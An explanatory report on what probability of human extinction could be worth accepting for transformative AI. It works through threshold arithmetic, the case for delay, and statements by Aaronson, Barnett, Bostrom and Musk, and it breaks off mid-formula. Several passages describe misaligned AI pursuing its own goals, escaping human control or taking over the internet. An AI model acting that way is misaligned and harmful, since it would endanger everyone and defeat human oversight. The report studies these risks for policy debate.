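# Accepting a few percent extinction risk for the benefits of transformative AI

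## The choice and its basic arithmetic

Transformative AI is AI that could change the economy and medicine at least as much as the industrial revolution changed life. Several companies are trying to build it. If it works as they hope, economies could grow several times faster than they do now, and medicine could cure the diseases most people die from. Some researchers think it could also kill everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström summarizes their reasoning in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Machines can in principle far surpass people at the skills needed to take over the world, and may do so before long. Unless their makers manage to give them goals that match human values, the machines may develop different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

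People who think advanced AI could bring great benefits but might also cause human extinction have to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. Some would refuse any appreciable risk of extinction. Others would build the AI if the risk stayed below some limit, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his at 2%. In this report, p is the probability that building advanced AI kills everyone, and p* is the highest p at which building it is still better than the alternative. People disagree about how large p* is and what someone must believe to arrive at a given value.

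Almost nobody's p* is exactly zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he would hardly be concerned about an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization. A one-in-a-million chance troubles him more. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he hesitates to forbid a risk solely because a tiny probability multiplied by a vast loss gives a large number. That hesitation is much harder to justify at 2%, because people deal with probabilities of that size all the time and the average loss is 160 million lives.

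### What the probability covers

Estimates of the danger from AI measure different outcomes, so one writer's estimate of "catastrophe" is not directly comparable with another's limit for extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a survey whose respondents gave a probability of 10% to a bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence and 5% to an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 5% can include other disasters, because extinction is only an example. Many writers refer instead to existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses P(doom) to mean extinction only. He adds that a misaligned system, one with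 goals its makers did not intend, might not kill everyone, so a person could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction.

The period a risk covers matters too. Here p is the one-time probability for the whole undertaking, across every company and every model. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 33% over forty years, which is more than a one-time risk of 10%. Häggström warns against applying a 2% limit to each new model separately, since the next model and every competitor's models would get the same allowance. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be just under one half.

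The risk that one company adds is different from the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the total is 10% if every company carries on and 9% if one of them stops. That company adds one percentage point, and its managers can truthfully call the addition small. Ten companies in the same position can all say so, and the total is still 10%. The managers are also comparing their plans with a world in which rivals build the AI anyway, whereas someone asking whether humanity should build it is comparing that with a world without it. A company may therefore judge its added risk worth taking even when nobody should accept the total.

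The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff objected to the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore whatever they are for, and argued that people should not consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits. If he is right, whether a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable depends on the benefits and the alternative. A gamble that is better than one alternative can still be worse than another, so an acceptable risk may not be the best one available.

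### The threshold rule

The simplest version of the choice has two options. Let V0 be the value of the baseline, meaning whatever happens if nobody builds the AI. Let V1 be the value of success, and set the value of extinction at 0. Building the AI yields V1 with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × V1. Building is better than the baseline when

(1 − p) × V1 > V0,

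which rearranges to

p < 1 − V0/V1.

The right-hand side is p*. The economist Charles Jones uses this rule in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his version, V0 and V1 are total human welfare without and with AI, and the risk arises only once, when AI is adopted.

Read in the other direction, the rule gives the smallest improvement that would justify a given risk.

| Extinction probability | Success must be better than the baseline by more than |
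|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.04% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

By the expected-value rule, a 2% risk of killing everyone is therefore acceptable if success is worth at least about 2.04% more than going without. If the baseline is worth 100, a 2% chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of 2, and a 98% chance of gaining 2.04 is an expected gain of about 2. For small risks, the required gain roughly equals the risk, and it climbs steeply only once the risk is large. People who accept the rule and expect AI to transform human life find it hard to reject a risk of a few percent, because the improvement they expect is far larger than the few percent they need.

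V0 and V1 measure people's preferences between gambles, not their incomes or lifespans. V1 is twice V0 if an even chance of V1 or extinction is exactly as good as V0 for certain. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. For someone who refuses it, a doubled lifespan is worth less than twice the original one, and a tenfold income may well be worth less than twice the present one. Using raw dollars or years in the rule gives a threshold that is too high for people with such preferences.

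The zero for extinction needs a word as well. Jones calls it a free normalization, and so it is, because adding the same amount to all three values leaves the comparison as it was. What counts is the distance between them. If the bad outcome has some value VX other than zero, the threshold becomes

p* = (V1 − V0) / (V1 − VX).

The threshold depends on how bad the disaster would be. If V0 = 100, V1 = 125 and extinction is valued at 0, the threshold is 20%. It rises to 33% for a catastrophe that leaves the world half as good as the baseline (VX = 50), and falls to 11% for a future of lasting misery as far below extinction as the present is above it (VX = −100).

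### Building later

The comparison so far has been between building transformative AI now and never building it. Most people who want to slow AI development want to build it later, when it is safer. Taking the gamble now can be much better than never building and still be worse than waiting.

Suppose again that V0 = 100 and V1 = 125, and that the risk today is 10%. Building now is worth 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, which is more than 100. Now suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 2%, but the delay would reduce the value of success by 5%. Building later is then worth 0.98 × 0.95 × 125, or about 116.4. Waiting is therefore better, even though the risk of building now is only half the 20% that the basic rule allows. Given the option to wait, building now would be best only if today's risk were below 6.9%.

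Jones similarly says that delay may be the best policy while the risk can still fall, and that calculations like his apply once it can fall no further. A value of p* calculated by comparing building with never building is therefore an upper limit on the risk worth accepting now. A higher risk rules out building now, but a lower one leaves open whether to build now or later.

How long to wait before launching transformative AI depends on what is lost by waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) treats humanity's survival as the only thing that matters. On that assumption, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than other dangers, such as nuclear war, lower humanity's chance of surviving until then. Bostrom counts the people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime, which strengthens the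 case against delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends much more patience, with AI developed slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. Binder's rule alone doesn't support so low a target. Defending that target requires believing that the extra years do little harm compared with what they protect, and that waiting would actually reduce the risk.

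The second condition may not hold. As Bostrom stresses, nobody has full control over when AI arrives. A pause might also push the work towards less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban. In the example, the ten-year delay would still be better than building now if the chance of it becoming permanent were under about 24%. That threshold would fall quickly if the delay improved safety by less.

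### What decides a verdict

Whether a given risk is acceptable depends on five inputs: the size of the risk, the benefit, the baseline, whose interests count, and who decides. The arithmetic doesn't determine any of them, so published models give very different thresholds. One calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 0.28%, and Bostrom's simplest case gives 97%.

The risk and the benefit are linked. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances in which it could raise living standards most. A modest AI that speeds up office work may have a low p, but its V1 is also modest. It would be a mistake to combine the low risk from that scenario with the cures for cancer from another.

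The baseline includes ordinary deaths and whatever else might destroy humanity. The worse the baseline is, the more risk it can justify. In the running example, if the world without AI were worth 95 instead of 100 and success were still worth 125, the threshold would rise from 20% to 24%.

There are two main positions on whose interests count. The existing-people view, which philosophers call person-affecting, is that only the interests of people alive now matter. Extinction is then as bad as the deaths of some eight billion people. The impersonal view is that the people who would exist later if humanity survived matter as well. Extinction is then worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed, which could far outnumber those of the present.

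The choice between the two views can change the threshold a lot. Suppose AI would double the value of present people's lives, from 1 unit to 2. On the existing-people view, p* is 50%. Now add future generations whose lives are worth 100 units in total, and assume that building the AI today would not improve those lives. V0 becomes 101, V1 becomes 102, and p* drops to just under 1%. But if building the AI also doubled the value of the future lives, p* would return to 50%. The impersonal view favors caution mainly because later generations, if they exist, could still get most of the benefit from an AI built somewhat later.

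Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that each year's delay in developing advanced technology forfeits an enormous number of worthwhile lives, but that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should still put safety ahead of speed. In his 2026 paper he instead considers only what is good for people alive today, and he warns in a preface to the online version that an all-things-considered judgment would have to include other important factors. Häggström was not satisfied with this warning. He objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the concern many people alive today have for future generations. The objection is a good one, because even if only living people count, their wishes for their descendants count too.

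The two views also disagree about whether a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the population. Jones's model treats them as equal, because each individual's risk of dying is the same. He concedes that many people feel there should be a distinction, and that respecting this feeling could lead to lower thresholds. The feeling is easy to justify on the impersonal view, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population but not from extinction.

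Even people who agree on all this may accept different levels of risk. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. By Binder's reasoning, a government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may rationally take a greater AI risk than would be right for humanity as a whole. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, they may take gambles that most of the people exposed would turn down.

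## Who has accepted such a risk, and in what words

Several prominent people have said how likely they think an AI disaster is, but fewer have said how likely it could be before they would want to stop. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may find it intolerable, may think it well worth running, or may not have decided. We learn something about their p* only if they also say whether the risk is worth running. If they think it is, their p* must be at least 10%.

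Other people are building the AI without having said whether the risk is acceptable. They may accept it, but they could have other reasons for carrying on.

### Explicit verdicts

Aaronson's 2% comes from his blog post *Should GPT exist?*, published on 22 February 2023. He is best known for his work on quantum computing, but at the time he was also working for OpenAI on safety measures such as a hidden statistical signal for identifying text written by AI. People had been telling him that OpenAI was risking the future of humanity. In reply, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

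The only benefit in Aaronson's bargain is knowledge, such as proofs of famous conjectures in mathematics, a quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness. He left out cures for disease and higher incomes, so someone with a Faust parameter of 2% could consistently accept a larger risk for the knowledge and the cures together. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so Aaronson's limit might be lower than 2% if the catastrophe were certain to kill everyone.

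The bargain also guarantees the answers if the catastrophe doesn't happen. By the threshold rule, a person whose limit is 2% thinks having the answers would make the world about 2.04% better. If avoiding the catastrophe brought only an even chance of getting the answers, the expected improvement would be half as large, and the same person should accept a risk of only about 1%. Real AI projects don't guarantee the answers, so the Faust parameter is an upper limit on the risk a person should accept from them for this benefit alone.

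Aaronson's main reason for wanting such systems to exist was "curiosity and wonder", but he gave others. ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. A ban would need government force or intense social pressure. He thought campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were saving the world, had made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis. He also pointed out that an AI able to destroy the world would have to be extremely impressive at some earlier point, though he conceded that impressive doesn't mean good.

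Most of these are arguments against banning the chatbots of 2023, and they don't help set a limit on extinction risk. The fact that ChatGPT had killed nobody is very weak evidence about a future machine able to kill everyone, and Aaronson himself expected that safety problems might soon become much more serious. The nuclear example is a fair warning that refusing a technology can do great harm, but it doesn't yield a percentage. The 2% depends on how much he wants to know the answers, and a less curious person would have a lower Faust parameter.

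One reader objected within hours that nobody could reasonably put the actual risk below 30%, so Aaronson, whose limit was 2%, ought to oppose the technology. Aaronson had not yet estimated the risk, and his limit alone could not settle the question. In March 2023, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he noted that some people had mistaken his Faust parameter for an estimate. He then put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%, and he favored continuing AI research "with extreme caution, but proceeding".

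His estimate of the risk now equaled his limit, so on the Faust parameter alone he should have been roughly indifferent. He favored proceeding because he also thought AI at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. The first person to comment on the post asked how extreme caution differed from regular caution. The question matters because someone can favor proceeding very carefully without favoring the way the companies actually proceed.

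The estimate was partly a joke. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson said he took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends who fear AI might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which all his other friends might. That gives about 2.2%. He may no longer hold the estimate. His 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the book of that name, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Aaronson admitted there that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update". If his estimate is now above 2% and his Faust parameter hasn't changed, his curiosity no longer justifies the risk.

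Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and wants it developed faster, cares more about medicine and prosperity than about answers to great questions. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) writes that he would delay AI by one year if that lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would not delay it by ten years to lower the probability by one point, which means he would accept an extra percentage point of extinction risk to get AI a decade sooner.

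Barnett argues that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die of disease and old age during those ten years. That figure looks too high, since Bostrom's paper puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in a decade. Barnett's conclusion still holds, because one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to only 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. His other example also holds, because about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, while a ten-point reduction in risk would save 800 million on average. If each death counts equally, a delay must lower the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point a year to break even.

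This count assumes that AI would prevent every ordinary death from the day it arrived. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a ten-year delay would mean 62 million more deaths, fewer than the 80 million that removing one percentage point of extinction risk would prevent, so the delay would be worthwhile. Counting lives alone, Barnett's verdict holds only if AI would prevent at least about one death in eight. He also counts the gains in prosperity, which would lower that requirement, but he still relies on medicine advancing very quickly once the AI exists.

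Barnett gives future generations little weight because, he argues, nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilization. He therefore regards human extinction by AI as a terrible disaster for the eight billion people alive, but one that would not end the prospects of intelligent life. Charlie Guthmann, a commenter on the essay, objected that his own values don't disappear when he dies, and that a misaligned AI might make poor use of the future by those values. Barnett's second reason works only for people who would be fairly content with what the AI built.

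Barnett also believes that the probability of extinction is "very low" and that delay would hardly reduce it. Aircraft, lifts and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, and he expects the same of AI. A commenter, titotal, agreed that people learn from using a technology but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that investigators can learn from a crashed aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone. Developers could still learn a good deal from smaller failures if those came first and resembled the fatal one.

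Another reader, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which has advanced biology, while slowing down the large language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett answered that he expects far more medical progress from general-purpose AI agents, because new treatments depend on whole industries. He observed that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI machines, which needed, among other things, plants for liquefying helium on a large scale. He thinks the abilities that make general agents useful also make them dangerous, so nobody can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit. But his essay doesn't show that he would accept a total risk of several percent, because both of his examples concern changes in the risk.

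Bostrom has gone much further, writing in the abstract of his 2026 paper that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". In his simplest calculation, which compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence, a risk of up to 97% is acceptable. He defended the idea in an interview with Steven Levy of *Wired* that spring. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes him calling himself a "fretful optimist" and saying that human life expectancy would probably rise if people developed AI, "even if it is quite risky". Levy objected that in the doomers' scenario nobody would be born afterwards either. Bostrom replied that this had concerned him a great deal, but that in the paper he was considering what would be best for people who already exist.

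Futurism's headline also calls extinction a risk "We Have to Take", which is stronger than anything the article quotes from Bostrom. He said the gamble would lengthen lives on average. To conclude that humanity should take it, a person must also believe that the average lifespan of people now alive is the right thing to maximize, and Bostrom doesn't claim that. In his preface to the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian report on the paper and the interview, adds that he doesn't recommend launching superintelligence immediately. His verdict is therefore only that a high risk can be worth accepting on the existing-people view. The 97% isn't the risk he would personally accept all things considered, and it isn't comparable with Aaronson's 2%.

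### Estimates that come without a clear verdict

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a chance of perhaps 10% to 20% "that it goes bad" (Fortune, 2024). He did not say in that remark whether the risk was worth taking. Someone could think a good outcome most likely and still refuse the gamble, just as most people would refuse to board an aircraft with an 80% chance of landing safely.

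Musk had made a more revealing comment earlier that year. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* quotes him as saying that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". He may have meant only that the good outcome is more likely, which again would not be a judgment that the risk is worth taking. If he meant that the benefits justify the danger given the odds, and if "bad" means extinction, his p* is at least as high as the risk he estimated. But he didn't define the bad outcome in either remark, and a 20% chance of something people could recover from would be much easier to accept than a 20% chance of extinction.

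Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, responded that Musk's estimate was "too conservative" and that the true probability was significantly higher. The exchange shows that the two men disagree about p, but not whether they disagree about p*. Musk might turn against AI if he came to share Yampolskiy's estimate, and Yampolskiy might or might not still reject AI if he came to share Musk's estimate of 10%.

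Estimates often come with a deadline too, which makes them harder to compare with a limit. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic forecast a probability of more than 10% that AI would kill all humans by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks, half seriously, whether there is any point in paying into a pension. Since p covers the whole undertaking and not just the next few years, anyone who believes this forecast should put p above 10%, possibly well above. Aaronson's 2% has no such deadline, but it covers only extinction in which the AI race plays a central part. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century far above 2%, and expected AI to be involved somehow in any that occurred.

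The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that she doubts we can learn much about the world from such numbers. Predictions are guesses, she says, and what people want influences what they predict. She also wonders whether everyone who gives an alarming forecast believes it, since for some it may be partly a marketing strategy. A warning that a product could end humanity implies that the product is very powerful, so the warning is weaker evidence of sincere belief when it comes from someone selling the product or raising money for it. Musk, for example, was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he spoke in Riyadh.

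Véliz adds that differences in appetite for risk probably help explain why some people play up the danger from AI and others play it down. A person's appetite for risk affects how much danger they will accept, not how much there is, so it shouldn't affect their estimate. If she is right, some people who want the benefits badly may be giving a low estimate of the risk when they actually have a high threshold for accepting it. Others may exaggerate the odds because they would oppose the technology even at much lower ones. Publishing both an estimate and a threshold, as Aaronson eventually did, makes this confusion easier to spot.

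### What building the AI reveals

Aaronson's experience at OpenAI suggests that we can't reliably infer that someone has accepted the risk from the fact that they build AI while thinking it might kill everyone. He made a similar inference about his colleagues, writing that none of them sneered at the case for shutting everything down, but that they obviously disagreed with it, "or they wouldn't be working there". Yet friends who thought OpenAI might have endangered the whole world urged him to keep working there on safety, in the same conversations in which they asked how he could defend its existence. Someone who fully shared their opinion of the company could therefore have taken the same job.

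A chief executive can be in a similar position. In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that he believed each head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his explanation that competitors would quickly take the place of any company that stopped, and its investors would remove whoever had stopped it. Russell wants governments to step in because he thinks the companies can't escape this situation by themselves.

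Suppose that the world without AI is worth 100, success is worth 125, extinction is worth 0, and an executive believes that the total risk of extinction is 30%. Building AI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 125 = 87.5, so she would prefer that nobody built it. But she can't stop everyone, and if her company withdraws, less careful rivals will finish the work and the risk will rise to 32%, which lowers the expected value to 85. She therefore does better by continuing, even though the most risk she would accept for humanity, her p*, is 20%. It would be wrong to infer from her conduct that her p* is at least 30%.

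The belief that others would build the AI anyway doesn't always justify carrying on. If the executive's company withdrew and the race slowed a little, lowering the risk to 28%, stopping would be worth 90 and continuing only 87.5, so on these values she should stop. Russell describes a case between the two, in which a replacement takes over and her departure changes almost nothing. Her salary, shares and ambition could then decide the matter, though none of them bears on how much extinction risk humanity should accept. To justify building on public-spirited grounds when she thinks the total risk unacceptable, she has to believe that her company improves the outcome. Executives have an obvious interest in believing this, and outsiders can't easily check it.

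An executive's response to proposals for slowing the whole industry is better evidence, because a general slowdown would remove the fear of falling behind. An executive who continues only because rivals would overtake them should welcome a slowdown, while one who thinks the present risk well worth taking and wants the benefits soon should resist it. The Irish Times reported that in September 2026 Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed calls to "slow the pace" of AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned that a swarm of AIs could be able to take over the entire internet within a year. The endorsements are roughly what one would expect from Russell's account, and they count against the idea that Musk and Altman consider the current pace the best one available.

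Endorsements of a slowdown are much weaker evidence about p*, because someone can support one and still accept a risk of 10% or 20% if no better option exists. Endorsing a proposal that may never bind anyone also takes little sacrifice, and a company may gain a reputation for responsibility from it. The evidence is stronger when a company halts its own work while its rivals continue, because it gives something up. Even then, the halt may mean only that a particular system is too dangerous with its current safeguards, and the company could later resume at a risk that most people would refuse.

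Véliz suggests that many technology executives may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. An executive who makes that mistake and builds the AI is willing to run a risk that he expects to fall mainly on other people. He might decide differently if he believed that he and his family were as likely to die as everyone else.

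## Russian roulette, risky surgery and other comparisons

Stuart Russell thinks the heads of the AI companies are caught in a race, and he blames governments for letting it continue. In a February 2026 interview with AFP, published by Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is "a total dereliction of duty". The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had already quoted him in April 2024 condemning "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain".

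Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy had gone further in an August 2023 essay. They wrote that building even a relatively safe superintelligence would be Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They argued that to control such a machine, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and check that they had done both correctly, which nobody could do for something far more intelligent than themselves. They saw "no hurry to develop superintelligence" and wanted a pause.

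Bostrom cites Hunt and Yampolskiy, and Russell's 2024 remark, as examples of a comparison he thinks is misplaced. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on his risk tolerance, how much he values later years, how much better he would feel, and whether a more skillful surgeon might become available.

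Häggström offers a third comparison, in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks Sam Altman had even more reason for restraint when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025.

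| | Russian roulette | Heart surgery | Jumping the bridge | Building transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death | 1 in 6 with one live round | Estimated from earlier operations | 1% | Disputed, with no earlier cases |
| Prize | None, or a thrill | Years of healthier life | Five minutes | Longer and richer lives |
| Baseline | The player lives on | The patient soon dies | Everyone arrives slightly late | Each person dies eventually, but humanity may continue |
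| Who acts | The player | A surgeon, with the patient's permission | A driver, who asks first | A few companies |
| Who bears the risk | The player | The patient | Everyone in the car | Everyone on Earth |
| Does waiting make it safer? | No | Possibly | Yes, within minutes | Possibly |
| Does the gamble repeat? | With each pull of the trigger | Rarely | Only if the driver makes a habit of it | Possibly with each release |

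### Odds, prizes and baselines

A revolver with one live round in six chambers kills the player about 17% of the time. By the threshold rule, a person should take that risk only for an outcome at least 20% better than not playing. With live rounds in five of the six chambers, the outcome would have to be at least six times as good. Aaronson's limit of 2% corresponds to one live round in a revolver with fifty chambers. People who call AI development Russian roulette may have very different risks in mind, and the risk in Hunt and Yampolskiy's version is far higher than a few percent.

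Russian roulette and risky surgery differ in what the person stands to gain and what happens if they decline, even when the odds are the same. An operation that kills one patient in six is as dangerous as a round of Russian roulette, yet someone with a few months to live might sensibly have it. Roulette is foolish even at much better odds because the player gains almost nothing and would have been fine without playing. Anyone who uses it as an argument against AI at any level of risk assumes that the benefits are trivial or that the baseline is safe. Bostrom is right to reject both assumptions. He answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

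But his heart patient is much sicker than the average person. The patient has months left, while Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about forty years. Someone with forty good years ahead has far more to lose from a risky operation and can spend far longer looking for a safer one. The patient's situation resembles that of the very old and the gravely ill, who are a small minority of the people the AI gamble would put at risk.

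The taxi passengers are at the other extreme. If each has forty years left, a 1% risk of death shortens their lives by almost five months on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes they would save. Counting only time, the jump would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in four million. On any plausible estimate of its benefits, transformative AI is a better trade than that. On Barnett's way of counting, a 1% risk to everyone equals the deaths from all causes over about fifteen months, and an offer to prevent that many deaths would need more careful consideration than an offer to save five minutes.

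Häggström acknowledges that the good GPT-5 might do is vastly greater than five minutes saved. He also notes that the taxi's 1% risk is known whereas nobody has a reliable probability for an AI release, that eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and that the driver at least asks permission. He thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The lack of permission clearly does, but the difference in scale alone doesn't, because multiplying the benefit and the harm by the same factor leaves the acceptable risk unchanged. For scale to support Häggström's argument, the harm has to grow by a larger factor than the benefit. That may well be true of one chatbot, which might bring its users some convenience a few months sooner, but it is less obvious for a machine that could cure most diseases.

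The missing probability is a problem for the surgery comparison too. A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many people have died in the same operation. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a closer comparison would be an operation that no surgeon had performed, on an organ that nobody fully understood. Häggström wants AI developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, and Hunt and Yampolskiy also want companies to bear the burden of proof. We expect much the same of a surgeon with a new technique, although we might accept weaker evidence if the patient is dying.

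### One operation on everybody

The heart patient also chooses for himself, as the player in Russian roulette normally does. But in Russell's version, the companies point the gun at everyone, including their own executives, and this is a large part of his complaint. Comparing AI to surgery instead doesn't answer that complaint. No patient's consent to his own operation could justify a surgeon in operating on eight billion people, even if the surgeon had calculated that they would live longer on average.

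One reader of the online version of Bostrom's paper objected that it leaves out the patient's own preferences, as though a utilitarian planner were deciding whether and when to operate. The reader said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought concern for children was a reason to launch later and concern for aging parents a reason to launch earlier, and his paper suggests that the two may roughly cancel out.

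The wish for the world not to end has no such counterweight. Although each person is dying, humanity is not, because births outnumber deaths. When a heart patient dies in surgery, his children, friends and work carry on without him. A failed superintelligence would end all of these. Someone might therefore accept a 10% risk of dying in an operation that would give them a long life, but refuse a 10% risk of everyone dying for the same reward. They could refuse because they want something to outlast them, even if they place no value on the welfare of people who don't yet exist.

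Häggström doubts that many people would accept even the personal bargain. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would take for the chance to live to a thousand, he expects they would be astonished by the question rather than answer 20% or 1%. He says it would be a kind of paternalism to go ahead on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want. His guess about their reaction is plausible, but it is hard to infer from astonishment how much risk people would accept. Some would refuse because they don't want to live for a thousand years, and others because they don't believe it is possible. Those who were only skeptical might accept a substantial risk if they came to believe it was.

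The patients' interests also differ. A surgeon can operate on an eighty-year-old with a failing heart and leave her healthy granddaughter alone, but launching a superintelligence would be like operating on both at once, and no single launch date would suit them both.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

Of the three comparisons, Russian roulette is the least useful for thinking about delay, because a player who waits a year faces the same number of live rounds. This matches one reading of Hunt and Yampolskiy, who believe that superintelligence can't be controlled. If they are right, a pause can't make superintelligence safe to build, and their argument supports never building it. Yet they also say they would welcome OpenAI stopping development of more powerful models and devoting all its computing power to making limited ones safe. That proposal is easier to defend if the danger can be reduced.

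A surgical patient can sometimes wait for a safer operation. Suppose an operation today carries a 10% risk of death, and a better surgeon arriving in six months would cut it to 4%. If the patient has a 5% chance of dying before then, waiting gives him a 91.2% chance of surviving, compared with 90% today. If his chance of dying in the meantime is 10%, waiting gives him only 86.4%, so he should have the operation now. For the world's population, the chance of dying in the next six months is only about 0.4%. A six-month delay that reduced the extinction risk by six percentage points would therefore save far more of the people now alive than would die during the delay.

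A patient may also have other treatments to try. A commenter suggested to Bostrom that, instead of gambling with everyone's life, people could have their bodies preserved at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine would revive them. Bostrom accepted that progress in such preservation, or better still in medicine that slows aging, would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. He thought preservation faced formidable social obstacles and noted that longevity medicine had advanced slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, and says it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years' time. The surgery comparison therefore depends heavily on the patient having no good alternative treatment, now or soon.

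Waiting can also go wrong. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The launch of superintelligence could be postponed in the same way if the people in charge were always too young and healthy to feel much urgency, because each generation of them would have good reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about it where a single government or international body controls the launch date.

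The taxi comparison is the best of the three at showing what hurrying would gain. The passengers will cross the canal whether or not the driver jumps, so jumping can only save them time. Likewise, if humanity could have the same AI more safely in ten years, building it now would gain only ten years of its benefits, because the later centuries of benefits would come either way. The comparison is misleading because the passengers know that the bridge will close again in five minutes and that nobody will come to harm before then. With AI, safety research may not finish on schedule, and people will die during the wait.

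An ambulance would combine the useful parts of the taxi and the operation. Suppose it carries four people, one of them seriously ill. Jumping the raised bridge has a 1% chance of killing all four, or 0.04 deaths on average. If waiting would raise the patient's chance of dying by more than four percentage points, jumping saves lives on average. Otherwise, the driver should wait. The AI question has the same form, except that the ambulance holds eight billion people, most of them not urgently ill, and the crew disagree about whether the risk of the jump is 1% or 90% and whether the bridge will ever come down.

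### When the gamble repeats

Bostrom's models assume a single launch of superintelligence, much as a heart patient usually has one operation. He acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may instead arrive through many small advances and deployments, but expects the same considerations to apply. Most of them do, although a risk limit that is tolerable for one launch may be intolerable when applied to each of many deployments.

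If every release carries an independent probability r of killing everyone, the probability of extinction after n releases is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

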